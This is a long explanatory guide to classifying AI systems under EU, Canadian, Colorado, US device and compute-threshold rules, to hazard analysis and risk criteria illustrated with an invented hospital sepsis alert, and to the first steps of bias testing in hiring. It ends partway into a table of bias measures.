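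The cost of delay is easy to get wrong because a company's losses can differ from the public's. The company's estimate will usually count all its lost sales, but the public loses very little if customers buy a rival's equally good product in the meantime. If the product is a better cancer test, the public loses more than the company does. The total should also include the cost of false alarms. If a system worth $2 billion to the public is safe 95% of the time, and testing has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking it when it is safe, this adds 0.95 × 0.1 × $2 billion, or $190 million. The total cost is then $390 million, which exceeds the $300 million saved. Peltzman's criticism of the drug law was largely about such costs, which are easy to overlook because nobody sees the products that never arrive.

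Often nobody can say whether the chance of harm is 2% or 5%. It then helps to calculate how likely the harm must be to justify the test. If the harm would cost $10 billion, the test averts it 60% of the time and the delay costs $200 million, the break-even chance is 200 ÷ (10,000 × 0.6), or about 3.3%. People who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above that figure. If they can't, a cheaper or quicker test lowers the break-even chance, which falls to about 0.8% if the delay costs $50 million.

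## Deciding which systems are covered and how strictly

An assessor first has to work out which rules apply to a system, because they determine what tests it needs, who must run them and by when. Lawmakers sort AI systems by purpose, by the kind of product they belong to, or by how much computing power was used to train the model, and one system can fall under all three kinds of rule. Each criterion is a rough substitute for risk, which nobody has measured at this stage.

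### Sorting by use: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has four tiers, and a system's use largely determines its tier.

| Tier | Example | Main consequence | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour | Nobody may sell or use it | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk, listed use | Ranking job applicants | Conformity assessment before sale | 2 December 2027 |
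| High-risk, regulated product | Software that reads medical scans | Conformity assessment as part of the product's existing checks | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | A customer-service chatbot | People must know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | A spam filter | Almost no specific duties | No date |

It makes sense to check the prohibitions first, because no test result can make a banned system legal. A program that scores applicants' interview answers is high-risk, but one that reads their emotions from their faces is generally illegal.

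In July 2026 the EU added prohibitions on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, these prohibitions can cover general image generators as well as those built for the purpose. If such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, the developer may not sell the system without reasonable safeguards, so an otherwise ordinary product can fall into the prohibited tier because it lacks a filter.

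A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of how it is used. The first category covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must also check the product. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude parts that only add convenience or improve performance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

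The use route depends on Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it also matches a listed use. The European Commission counts a program that targets job adverts at particular people as high-risk, since it affects who hears about a vacancy. A program that checks adverts for discriminatory wording falls outside the list because it doesn't select people.

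### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk tier under Article 6(3). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the four grounds, any one of which is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, without changing the outcome.
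- It detects departures from past patterns of decisions, and a person properly reviews whatever it finds.
- It does preparatory work, such as finding the relevant legal provisions for an official.

No system that profiles people qualifies. Profiling here means processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. This rules out most programs that score applicants, even if they play only a small part in the decision.

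A small difference in function can still decide whether a system is high-risk. The Commission would exempt a program that organises CVs into a searchable database for recruiters, but it treats a program as high-risk if recruiters enter criteria and get back a shortlist. A supplier could make the exempt program high-risk by adding a "best matches" button.

The developer decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasons before release and enter the system in an EU database, and national authorities can demand to see the assessment. The European Commission says there is no separate test of whether the system is dangerous, so a system that meets one of the grounds and does no profiling can be exempt even though some risk remains.

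*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites two legal scholars who criticise this part of the Act. Sandra Wachter argues that industry lobbying produced broad exemptions, and Martin Ebers argues that the tiers are rigid and that developers largely certify themselves. The Commission's narrow reading partly answers Wachter, at least for hiring. It does little to address Ebers's objection, because a developer's wrongful exemption of its own system may go undetected until an authority checks. The guidelines are also still a draft and will not bind courts. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version.

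The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also clarified the grace period. If a developer lawfully sells one unit of a system before the cut-off date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An assessor therefore needs the date of first sale and a history of design changes as well as a description of the product.

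### Canada's questionnaire and Colorado's rewritten law

Canada's federal government uses a score instead of a list. Before a department starts using a system that makes or supports decisions about people, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire of around a hundred questions. Topics include whose interests are at stake, what data the system uses and whether its effects can be undone. The answers are converted into risk points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four impact levels.

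| Score | Level | Typical effects of a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–25% | I | Brief and reversible |
| 26–50% | II | Short-term and probably reversible |
| 51–75% | III | Lasting and hard to reverse |
| 76–100% | IV | Permanent |

At level II and above, experts must review the system. At level III and above, a person must make the final decision. Level IV systems also need permission from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration.

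Safeguards can lower the level. A department gets 15% off its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, and nothing off if it earns less. The reduction would move a project at 55% from level III to level II. Departments fill in the form themselves, so a team just above a boundary has a reason to answer in its own favor. They have to publish the results, so an outside assessor can check the few answers that decided the level.

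Colorado's 2024 law would have regulated high-risk systems according to their use, much as the EU does, and required companies using them to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments. The state postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court then blocked enforcement on 27 April while a legal challenge went ahead. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, and the original law never took effect.

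Colorado's new law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person, in fields such as employment, lending, housing and health care. It mostly requires notice, record-keeping and a chance for human review. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objects that many industries likely to use such technology are exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. The law now focuses on how companies treat people when they use AI, with much less on checking the system first. Unlike New York City's hiring law, it does not require employers to test a system before using it.

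The law replacing the Colorado AI Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date on 20 November. The detailed rules were not final in October. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that businesses would get them only shortly before the law took effect. The state had not offered a delay and had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

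### Sorting by product: US medical devices

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I contains low-risk products such as bandages, most of which need no review before sale. Most class II devices, including a great deal of imaging software, go through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the drug and device law. Class III contains the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, which normally need premarket approval. To get it, the maker usually has to run clinical trials. A device with no predecessor starts in class III, but if its risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask for a lower class through the De Novo route.

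Under 510(k), the maker picks a "predicate", a similar device already lawfully on sale, and must show that the new device has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparison with a still older device, so after several rounds the newest product may look little like the first.

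*Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI devices that the FDA has authorised, 96% of them through the 510(k) route. Yearly authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024.

*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 FDA-authorised AI devices and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them, or 43%. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. The FDA may have seen unpublished data on some of the others, but hospitals can't use that data to choose between products.

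Kim argues that judging machine learning by its similarity to an older device is a mistake in principle. Two catheters of the same shape and material will behave in much the same way, but two programs that look for the same disease may have learned from different patients and so miss different cases, even if their descriptions are identical. Software caused this kind of trouble in the 1980s, when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, killed patients with overdoses. Its maker had reused software from an earlier model without fully checking that it suited the new one.

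The FDA can and does ask for performance data in 510(k) reviews, and for AI that reads scans it usually wants results on a set of past images. Kim therefore goes too far in describing 510(k) as designed to eliminate safety and efficacy testing. The route is better described as a check that a program performs acceptably on stored images, which does not show whether patients do better when a hospital uses it.

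### Sorting by computing power or ability

A general-purpose model has no single use or product category, so lawmakers have turned to the amount of computation used to train it. The unit is the total number of arithmetic operations, often written as FLOPs. (It is a total, not a speed, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, expands the abbreviation as operations "per second".)

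A common estimate for language models is 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. With 15 trillion tokens of training text, the estimate gives:

| Parameters | Training operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
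| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 2 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In California, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither the EU nor California requires these models to be approved before release. California leaves the use of outside evaluators optional, while Illinois has recently made it compulsory, according to CSIS.

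Counting operations is useful mainly because a developer can do it before training starts and there is little to dispute. But the count is only loosely related to danger, and the relationship weakens over time. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in 2028, well below California's threshold, and 4.4 × 10^24 in 2029, below the EU's too. The model would be just as dangerous, but neither threshold would cover it. Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, a growing number of unremarkable models will cross the thresholds.

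Models can also gain abilities that the count largely misses, for example by using tools or reasoning for longer. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold and letting a developer argue that a model above it is not dangerous. Sorting models directly by ability would be better in principle, but it requires an initial test to decide which models need further testing. The US federal scheme of June 2026 sorts models this way, using a classified benchmark.

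### Three systems under each regime

The hiring screener below ranks CVs for a private employer. The triage tool flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, so a radiologist reads them first. The chatbot runs on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations by a company with several billion dollars in revenue.

| Regime | Hiring screener | Chest X-ray triage tool | Frontier chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
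| EU AI Act, by use or product | High-risk, as a listed use | High-risk, as a medical device needing an outside check | Transparency duties, and high-risk if its maker leaves listed uses open |
| Canada's assessment | Not covered, but a federal department's own screener would be | Not covered in an ordinary hospital | Covered if a department uses it to help decide cases |
| Colorado from 2027 | Covered if it materially influences hiring | Health care is a listed field, but exemptions may apply | Covered only where someone uses it for such a decision |
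| US device law | Not a device | Class II, through 510(k) | Not a device unless its maker intends a medical use |
| EU computing threshold | Far below | Far below | Above |
| California computing threshold | Far below | Far below | Above, with the large developer's duties |

The FDA's review route for the triage tool depends largely on whether a similar product has already been authorised. In 2018 the FDA authorised ContaCT, which flags suspected strokes on brain scans, through the De Novo route. That created a class II category for triage software, and makers of chest X-ray tools have since used it to go through 510(k), the route for devices similar to one already on the market. The EU treats such tools about as strictly, but based on whether medical device law already requires an outside check.

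The chatbot is the hardest to classify. The total computing used to train its model determines the developer's duties as a model maker, but doesn't show how a bank or an employer will use the chatbot. If an employer builds its CV screener on the chatbot's model, the screener is high-risk in its own right, and the developer's safety tests don't replace a bias test on real applications.

### Common errors in classification

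Describing a product as merely advisory, as suppliers often do, does not by itself change how the EU classifies it. The European Commission classes a CV-ranking program as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. Human oversight is also a requirement for high-risk systems, so it can hardly exempt a system from that tier. Suppliers and employers have more room to argue that a product is advisory in Colorado. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, the law's definition includes output that only helps to "guide, or assist" a decision, but the duties apply only if the influence is material. An employer who argues that it isn't should have interview figures to support the claim. If recruiters interview 95% of the people the program ranks highly and 2% of the rest, the program is effectively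 making the decision.

The same claim fails for the X-ray tool. US law excludes some software that advises doctors, but not software that analyses medical images. The radiologist will eventually read every X-ray, but a collapsed lung that the tool misses may wait behind less urgent cases.

Another error is to split a system into parts and classify each one separately. Suppose a supplier sells three programs: one extracts facts from CVs, one turns the facts into scores, and one displays the applicants in order. On its own, the extraction program looks as if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission would assess all three together if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work in a chain. It helps to trace one application from arrival to rejection and list every program that processed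 it. Interview scheduling can stay off the list if it is separate and has no effect on who gets an interview.

The most awkward cases are uses that the maker says it never intended. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on everything the maker supplies, including advertisements and technical documents. If a chatbot's terms of service forbid its use in hiring but the company's website shows a recruiter ranking CVs with it, the European Commission would not accept the exclusion. It would also treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if the maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out the high-risk uses listed in the Act, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this reading, many general chatbots will be high-risk unless their makers rewrite their marketing.

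A customer can take on a provider's legal duties by changing a system's purpose. The Act defines a provider as the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, but an employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants also takes on those duties, including the conformity assessment. The original developer must normally supply documents and technical access. Under the Omnibus, it doesn't have to if it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer should therefore find out what help it will get before it starts building.

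## Finding the hazards and judging the risk

An assessor can learn very little about how a system could hurt someone from knowing which rules cover it. Makers of medical devices identify hazards and judge risks using ISO 14971, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), while aircraft makers use more numerical methods. Both approaches start from a specific use. The example below is an invented sepsis alert, a program that reads hospital patients' vital signs and blood results and warns nurses when it calculates that sepsis is likely. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delaying treatment can be fatal.

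### Stating the use and listing the hazards

The maker first writes down who will use the product, on whom, where and for what. Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* explains that this statement also defines misuse as any use outside those boundaries. The statement for the sepsis alert might be "adults on general wards, whose nurses also check them for sepsis every four hours". That excludes use on children, in intensive care, or in a hospital that stops the four-hourly checks because it has bought the alert.

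The maker has to plan for misuse, deliberate or not, that follows from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a nurse may assume that a patient is well because the program has raised no alert. A separate international standard on usability engineering classes sabotage and reckless use as "abnormal use", meaning acts that no reasonable change to the user interface would prevent. This distinction is hard to apply to a public chatbot, because some users will certainly try to break the chatbot.

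ISO 14971 also distinguishes a hazard from the situation that exposes someone to it and from the resulting harm. If the program reads a missing blood result as normal, that is a hazard, but it endangers nobody until a septic patient's sample is late. Writing out all three shows where a safeguard could prevent the hazard from leading to harm.

| Hazard | Who is exposed | Possible harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
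| The program reads a missing blood result as normal | A septic patient whose sample is late | Late treatment, organ damage or death |
| It gives many false alarms | Patients without sepsis, and septic patients whose nurses have stopped responding | Needless antibiotics, or late treatment |
| It relies heavily on a fast heartbeat | A septic patient on beta blockers, which slow the heart | Late treatment |
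| It works so well that nurses check less carefully | The few septic patients it misses | Late treatment |

### What each method finds and misses

A functional hazard assessment identifies what would happen if each of the system's functions stopped or went wrong. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aircraft, has manufacturers do this early and update it as the design develops. If the sepsis alert's screen goes blank, nurses know to rely on their own checks. It is much worse if the screen looks normal but the scores are six hours old, because nobody knows anything is wrong. The method can miss combinations of faults that look minor individually but may be catastrophic together. It also depends heavily on the experience of the people doing it.

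Failure mode and effects analysis is a bottom-up method in which engineers list each component, the ways it can fail and what each failure would do to the whole system. This suits the alert's data feed, server and pagers. But the FAA says that an exhaustive part-by-part analysis is no longer practical even for modern microcircuits, so engineers analyse larger blocks and make pessimistic assumptions about them. A neural network is even harder to analyse this way, because no part of it has broken when it misses a patient. Engineers also can't tell from an entry such as "model gives wrong score" which patients it will miss.

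Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, to find dangerous interactions, including those that occur when every part works. The analyst names the losses to prevent and draws a diagram of who or what controls what. For the alert, the diagram shows that the program warns the nurse, the nurse calls the doctor, the doctor treats the patient, and the patient's readings go back to the program. For each warning or instruction, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon, and then looks for ways each of these could happen.

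Suppose the program is designed to suppress alerts about a patient for eight hours after a nurse dismisses one, to avoid nagging. A nurse correctly dismisses a false alarm, and two hours later the patient develops sepsis, but the program gives no alert. The program worked as designed and the nurse made no mistake, so a list of component failures would not include this case. An analyst using STPA would find it by asking when the absence of an alert is unsafe. But STPA produces no probabilities, so the analyst can end up with hundreds of scenarios and no ranking. It will also miss anyone left off the diagram, such as agency nurses who can't log in to the system.

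A fault tree works down from one bad outcome to the combinations of events that could cause it, and it can produce a probability for that outcome. Building one takes effort, so it makes sense to keep fault trees for the worst outcomes found with the other methods.

### Rating severity, and aviation's numbers

Aviation ties each grade of severity to a maximum probability and, for software, to a design assurance level.

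| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet | Of which checked independently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10^-7 | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10^-5 | C | 62 | 5 |
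| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10^-3 | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 | 0 |

A probability of 10^-9 per hour means once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years logs 90 million hours, so a catastrophic failure at that rate would happen 0.09 times on average over the fleet's life. The FAA also forbids designs in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

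The figure of 10^-9 goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a rate of 10^-7 per flight hour. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or 10^-9.

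The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) applies the same reasoning to small aircraft, which have a worse accident history. Light single-engine aircraft had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility. Systems caused about a tenth of these, and the FAA assumed ten possible catastrophic failures, which gives a limit of 10^-6 per hour for each. This is a thousand times looser than the limit for an airliner. Regulators based both limits on existing accident rates, not on what risk passengers said they would accept, and tried to stop new systems from making those rates worse. An AI developer can copy the method only where someone has kept a comparable record of accidents, which nobody has done for most uses of AI.

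Aviation software is assigned a level instead of a failure probability. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid such probabilities and rely on a disciplined process for finding mistakes. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, a maker should satisfy every objective that the software standard DO-178C sets for the assigned level. One objective is to trace each line of code to a requirement. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires someone other than the author to do the checking for twelve more objectives. The level also depends on the aircraft. In the main system of a light single-engine aircraft, software that could cause a catastrophe typically needs level C, while in a commuter aircraft it needs level A.

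An AI developer could adopt similar levels, requiring more documents and more independent review for more dangerous uses. But some of the objectives can't be applied to a trained network, because nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

Aviation's severity scale also suits AI systems poorly. A missed sepsis case that kills one person would count as hazardous, not catastrophic, even if the same program kills one person a week in different hospitals. A CV-screening program that rejects every applicant over fifty would be rated as having no safety effect. Assessors of either system need a scale that counts how many people a fault affects over time, and the scale for CV screening also needs to include lost jobs.

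Severity ratings also depend on assumptions about how people will respond. Boeing had rated an unintended activation of the 737 MAX software that pushed the aircraft's nose down as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. In both 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor set the software off repeatedly and the pilots could not recover. Levy and Perl note that no commercial crash on record has come from a failure in software certified under DO-178, but this is less reassuring given that the 737 MAX software largely did what its requirements specified. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting pilots' response times, and the agency's 2024 guidance does so.

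### A fault tree for the sepsis alert

The outcome at the top of this tree is that nobody treats a septic patient in time. Suppose the model misses 1 septic patient in 100 and the nurses' checks miss 1 in 10. If this outcome occurs only when both miss the patient, and their errors are independent, its probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

The errors are probably not independent, because nurses who trust the alert may look less carefully at patients it hasn't flagged. If they miss half of those patients instead of a tenth, the figure is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. Five times as many patients then go untreated, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

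The tree also omits the case where the model gives a warning but the patient goes untreated because a nurse who has seen too many false alarms dismisses it. If nurses dismiss 1 true alert in 50, this branch adds 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.02, which is more than everything else in the tree.

| Assumption | Calculation | Untreated | In a hospital group with 2,000 septic patients a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
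| Independent errors | 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Nurses trust the silence and miss half | 0.01 × 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 10 |
| They also dismiss 1 true alert in 50 | 0.005 + 0.99 × 0.02 | About 1 in 40 | About 50 |

Aviation analysts would not use the nurses' 1 in 10, because the FAA says that putting probabilities on crew errors is not currently feasible. Instead, specialists judge whether the crew will notice a warning and have time to act. If so, the analysts assume the crew will act, and if not, the maker has to change the design. A hospital can do somewhat better by checking old records to see how often its nurses missed sepsis. But records from before the alert can't show how nurses will behave once they have it, which matters most in this example.

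The denominator of a quoted probability is also worth checking. Van Vroonhoven notes that makers can state the chance of harm per use, per device, per hour or within a population. If 5% of admitted patients have sepsis, a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 septic patients is the same as 1 in 20,000 admissions, so a supplier can make the alert look twenty times safer by quoting the second figure.

### From an aircraft target to a neural network

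Pai's paper tries to connect an aircraft's safety target to the accuracy needed from a model inside it. Its example is a camera and neural network that warn pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a "No Entry" sign. The pilots also watch for signs themselves, so losing the warning is only a minor failure, with a target of 10^-3 per flight hour. The paper uses a fault tree to allot part of that target to missed signs. After adjusting for the two signs on an average flight, it arrives at a limit of 2 × 10^-4, or one miss in 5,000 taxi operations.

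The system gives a warning if the network detects the sign in at least six of twelve images, so it fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image is an independent try, the formula for repeated coin tosses gives the chance of failure. Pai finds that the system stays within the limit as long as the network misses the sign in no more than about 12.4% of images, and sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. At 10%, the formula gives a failure rate of about one in 20,000 operations.

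A network that misses a tenth of its images could meet an aircraft safety target only because the calculation assumes that its misses are independent. But twelve pictures taken by one camera within a few seconds are very alike, so if low sun hides the sign in one, it probably hides it in all twelve. In the extreme case where the network always misses all twelve or none, the system fails in 1 operation in 10, which is 500 times the limit. The same formula also gives the implausible result that a network that misses 1 image in 50 would meet a target of one in a billion.

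Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting a requirement, provided that nobody uses it to verify the finished system. The second half of that is right and important. The first half is less convincing, because a network could meet the 10% requirement and still fail the safety target it came from. A requirement on whole approaches to a sign would avoid the problem. The paper also leaves out false alarms and sets requirements without testing a network against them. It is still useful, because it shows each step from a harm to a number that a machine-learning team can measure, and anyone can see which step is weak. (Whether tests could ever demonstrate a rate as low as 10^-9 is a separate problem.)

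### Deciding what is tolerable

Medicine has no equivalent of aviation's table of targets. The current edition of ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019) requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Top management sets the policy, taking account of regulations, other standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of the people affected. Many companies use a chart of severity against probability, coloured to show which combinations are unacceptable. Van Vroonhoven stresses that such a chart alone is not enough. For example, a published standard's technical solution to a hazard may determine how far the manufacturer must reduce the risk.

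The criteria belong in the plan, before any results come in. ISO (2026) repeats this in the final draft of its guidance on medical devices that use machine learning, because developers who already have test results may set a standard that their product happens to meet. The draft also separates performance criteria from risk criteria. "Detects 95% of sepsis cases" is a performance criterion, while a risk criterion would limit how many patients may be harmed, and how badly. The guidance adds no requirements to ISO 14971. The version published in June (ISO, 2026) does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, so the makers of a medical chatbot have to work out much of this for themselves.

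Article 9 of the EU AI Act resembles ISO 14971 but also covers harm to fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. It must consider the effects on children and other vulnerable groups, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it set in advance. It must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The article covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so the hospital is largely responsible for the risks of a ward with too few nurses.

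Article 27 puts a different duty on some of the organisations that use these systems. Before first use, they must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes:

- the process in which they will use the system, and for how long and how often
- the groups of people it is likely to affect and the harm it could do them
- who will oversee it, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

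They then notify the national authority of the results, but they don't need permission to go ahead. The duty falls on public bodies, on private companies that provide public services, and on companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that ranks job applicants with AI must do the assessment, but a private furniture maker using the same program need not. The sepsis alert would normally be exempt too, even in a public hospital, because it is high-risk as a medical device and Article 27 covers only the listed uses. An organisation can't simply reuse the provider's Article 9 file, because the provider doesn't know, for example, which applicants the council will reject or how they can appeal.

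Levy and Perl object that neither the AI Act nor any other major framework defines acceptable risk in numbers. They are right about the AI Act, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models also leaves developers to set their own limits. But their comparison with aviation is weaker than it looks, because the binding aviation rule uses the phrase "extremely improbable", and the figure of 10^-9 appears in guidance that a manufacturer may decline to follow. The figure also does not apply to software, the part of an aircraft most like an AI model. Medical device makers have worked for decades under a standard that sets no numerical limit on risk.

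They propose that an authority should set the acceptable failure probability and the conditions of use, and that a statistical test should then check the system against them. Separating these steps is a good idea, because engineers alone shouldn't decide how much risk to accept. The test is less satisfactory. It makes small random changes to inputs and measures how often the answer changes, and the version for whole categories starts only from inputs that the model already classifies correctly. It would therefore show whether the sepsis alert's correct answers are stable, but not how many septic patients the alert misses.

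The objection is strongest where no outsider reviews the developer's chosen limit. In the EU, an outside body generally checks a medical device like the sepsis alert, but most providers of CV-screening programs will assess their own products. Two of these providers could set very different limits on wrongful rejections and both claim to comply. An assessor should ask what the limit is, who chose it and why, and request proof that it predates the test results.

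### Reducing the risk and judging what remains

Article 9 requires the provider to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add safeguards against the remaining risks, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. For the sepsis alert, the provider could change the design to show "no recent blood result" instead of a low score. As a safeguard, it could have nurses record their own judgement before they see the program's. An instruction in the manual not to rely on the alert would be the easiest measure to add, but probably the least effective.

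The fault tree helps the team choose between measures. Making the nurses' checks independent again would reduce the number of untreated patients from about 50 a year to about 42. Halving the share of true alerts that nurses dismiss would reduce it to about 30, so the team should work on false alarms first.

A measure can also increase the harm. Suppose the team makes the model more sensitive, so that it misses 1 patient in 200 instead of 1 in 100, but the extra false alarms lead nurses to dismiss 1 true alert in 25. The total is now 0.005 × 0.5 + 0.995 × 0.04, or about 0.042. That is about 85 untreated patients a year, more than before the change, even though the model misses fewer patients.

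Hidden faults need separate attention because they become more dangerous the longer they go unnoticed. For certain serious hidden faults, the FAA accepts a design if the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is no more than 1 in 1,000. By that rule, a data feed that silently fails once in 5,000 hours needs a check at least every five hours. The FAA prefers automatic monitoring to scheduled inspections, and software monitoring is usually easy to add.

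Finally, the maker has to judge all the remaining risks together, because a dozen tolerable risks may add up to an intolerable product. Under ISO 14971, the maker weighs the total against the benefit. If nurses without the alert would miss 1 septic patient in 10, or 200 a year, even the version that leaves 50 untreated is a large improvement, provided the needless antibiotics do less harm than the alert prevents. But if most of those 50 take beta blockers, the alert may have made patients on these drugs worse off than they were with nurses alone, and the average for the whole hospital group would not show it.

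## Testing for bias

An employer's overall figures can hide a program that turns away most of its female applicants, just as a hospital's average can hide harm to one group of patients. To test for bias, the assessor works through seven steps:

1. Choose the decision to test and the groups to compare.
2. Obtain records of the decisions and of who belongs to each group.
3. Choose a measure.
4. Compute it for each group.
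5. Test whether chance could explain the gap.
6. Look for the cause.
7. Fix the gap or justify it.

As with risk criteria, the assessor should choose the measure before seeing any results.

### The decision, the groups and the records

A bias test should examine the decision that affects the person. If a program scores CVs from 0 to 100 and recruiters interview only people above 80, the test should compare the share of each group that scores above 80, because men and women could have the same average score while very few women reach the cut-off.

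The law often sets a minimum list of groups to check, but testers need to check combinations of those groups too. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications each from Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and its program passes 20 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 white men and 20 white women. The pass rate is 30% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants, but Black men pass half as often as Black women.

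Combining results from different jobs can show a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any one job. For example, a program might pass half of all applicants for an engineering job and a tenth of all applicants for a marketing job, whatever their sex. If 300 men and 100 women apply for the engineering job, and 100 men and 300 women for the marketing job, the program passes 160 of 400 men and 80 of 400 women. Women pass at half the rate of men overall, although the program treats them alike in each job. Combining jobs can also hide a real gap, so it is better to test each job separately if there are enough applicants.

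### What each measure is for

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages the group, but it does not prove discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job-discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

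The rule works poorly when almost everyone passes. If a program passes 98% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.82, which satisfies the rule. But the program rejects 2% of men and 20% of women, so a woman is ten times as likely to be rejected.

The impact ratio also takes no account of who could do the job. Other measures do, but they need more information.

| Measure | What should match across groups | What it is for | Main weakness |
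| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impact ratio | The share of applicants who pass | Spotting unequal results when nobody knows who is suitable | Ignores suitability |
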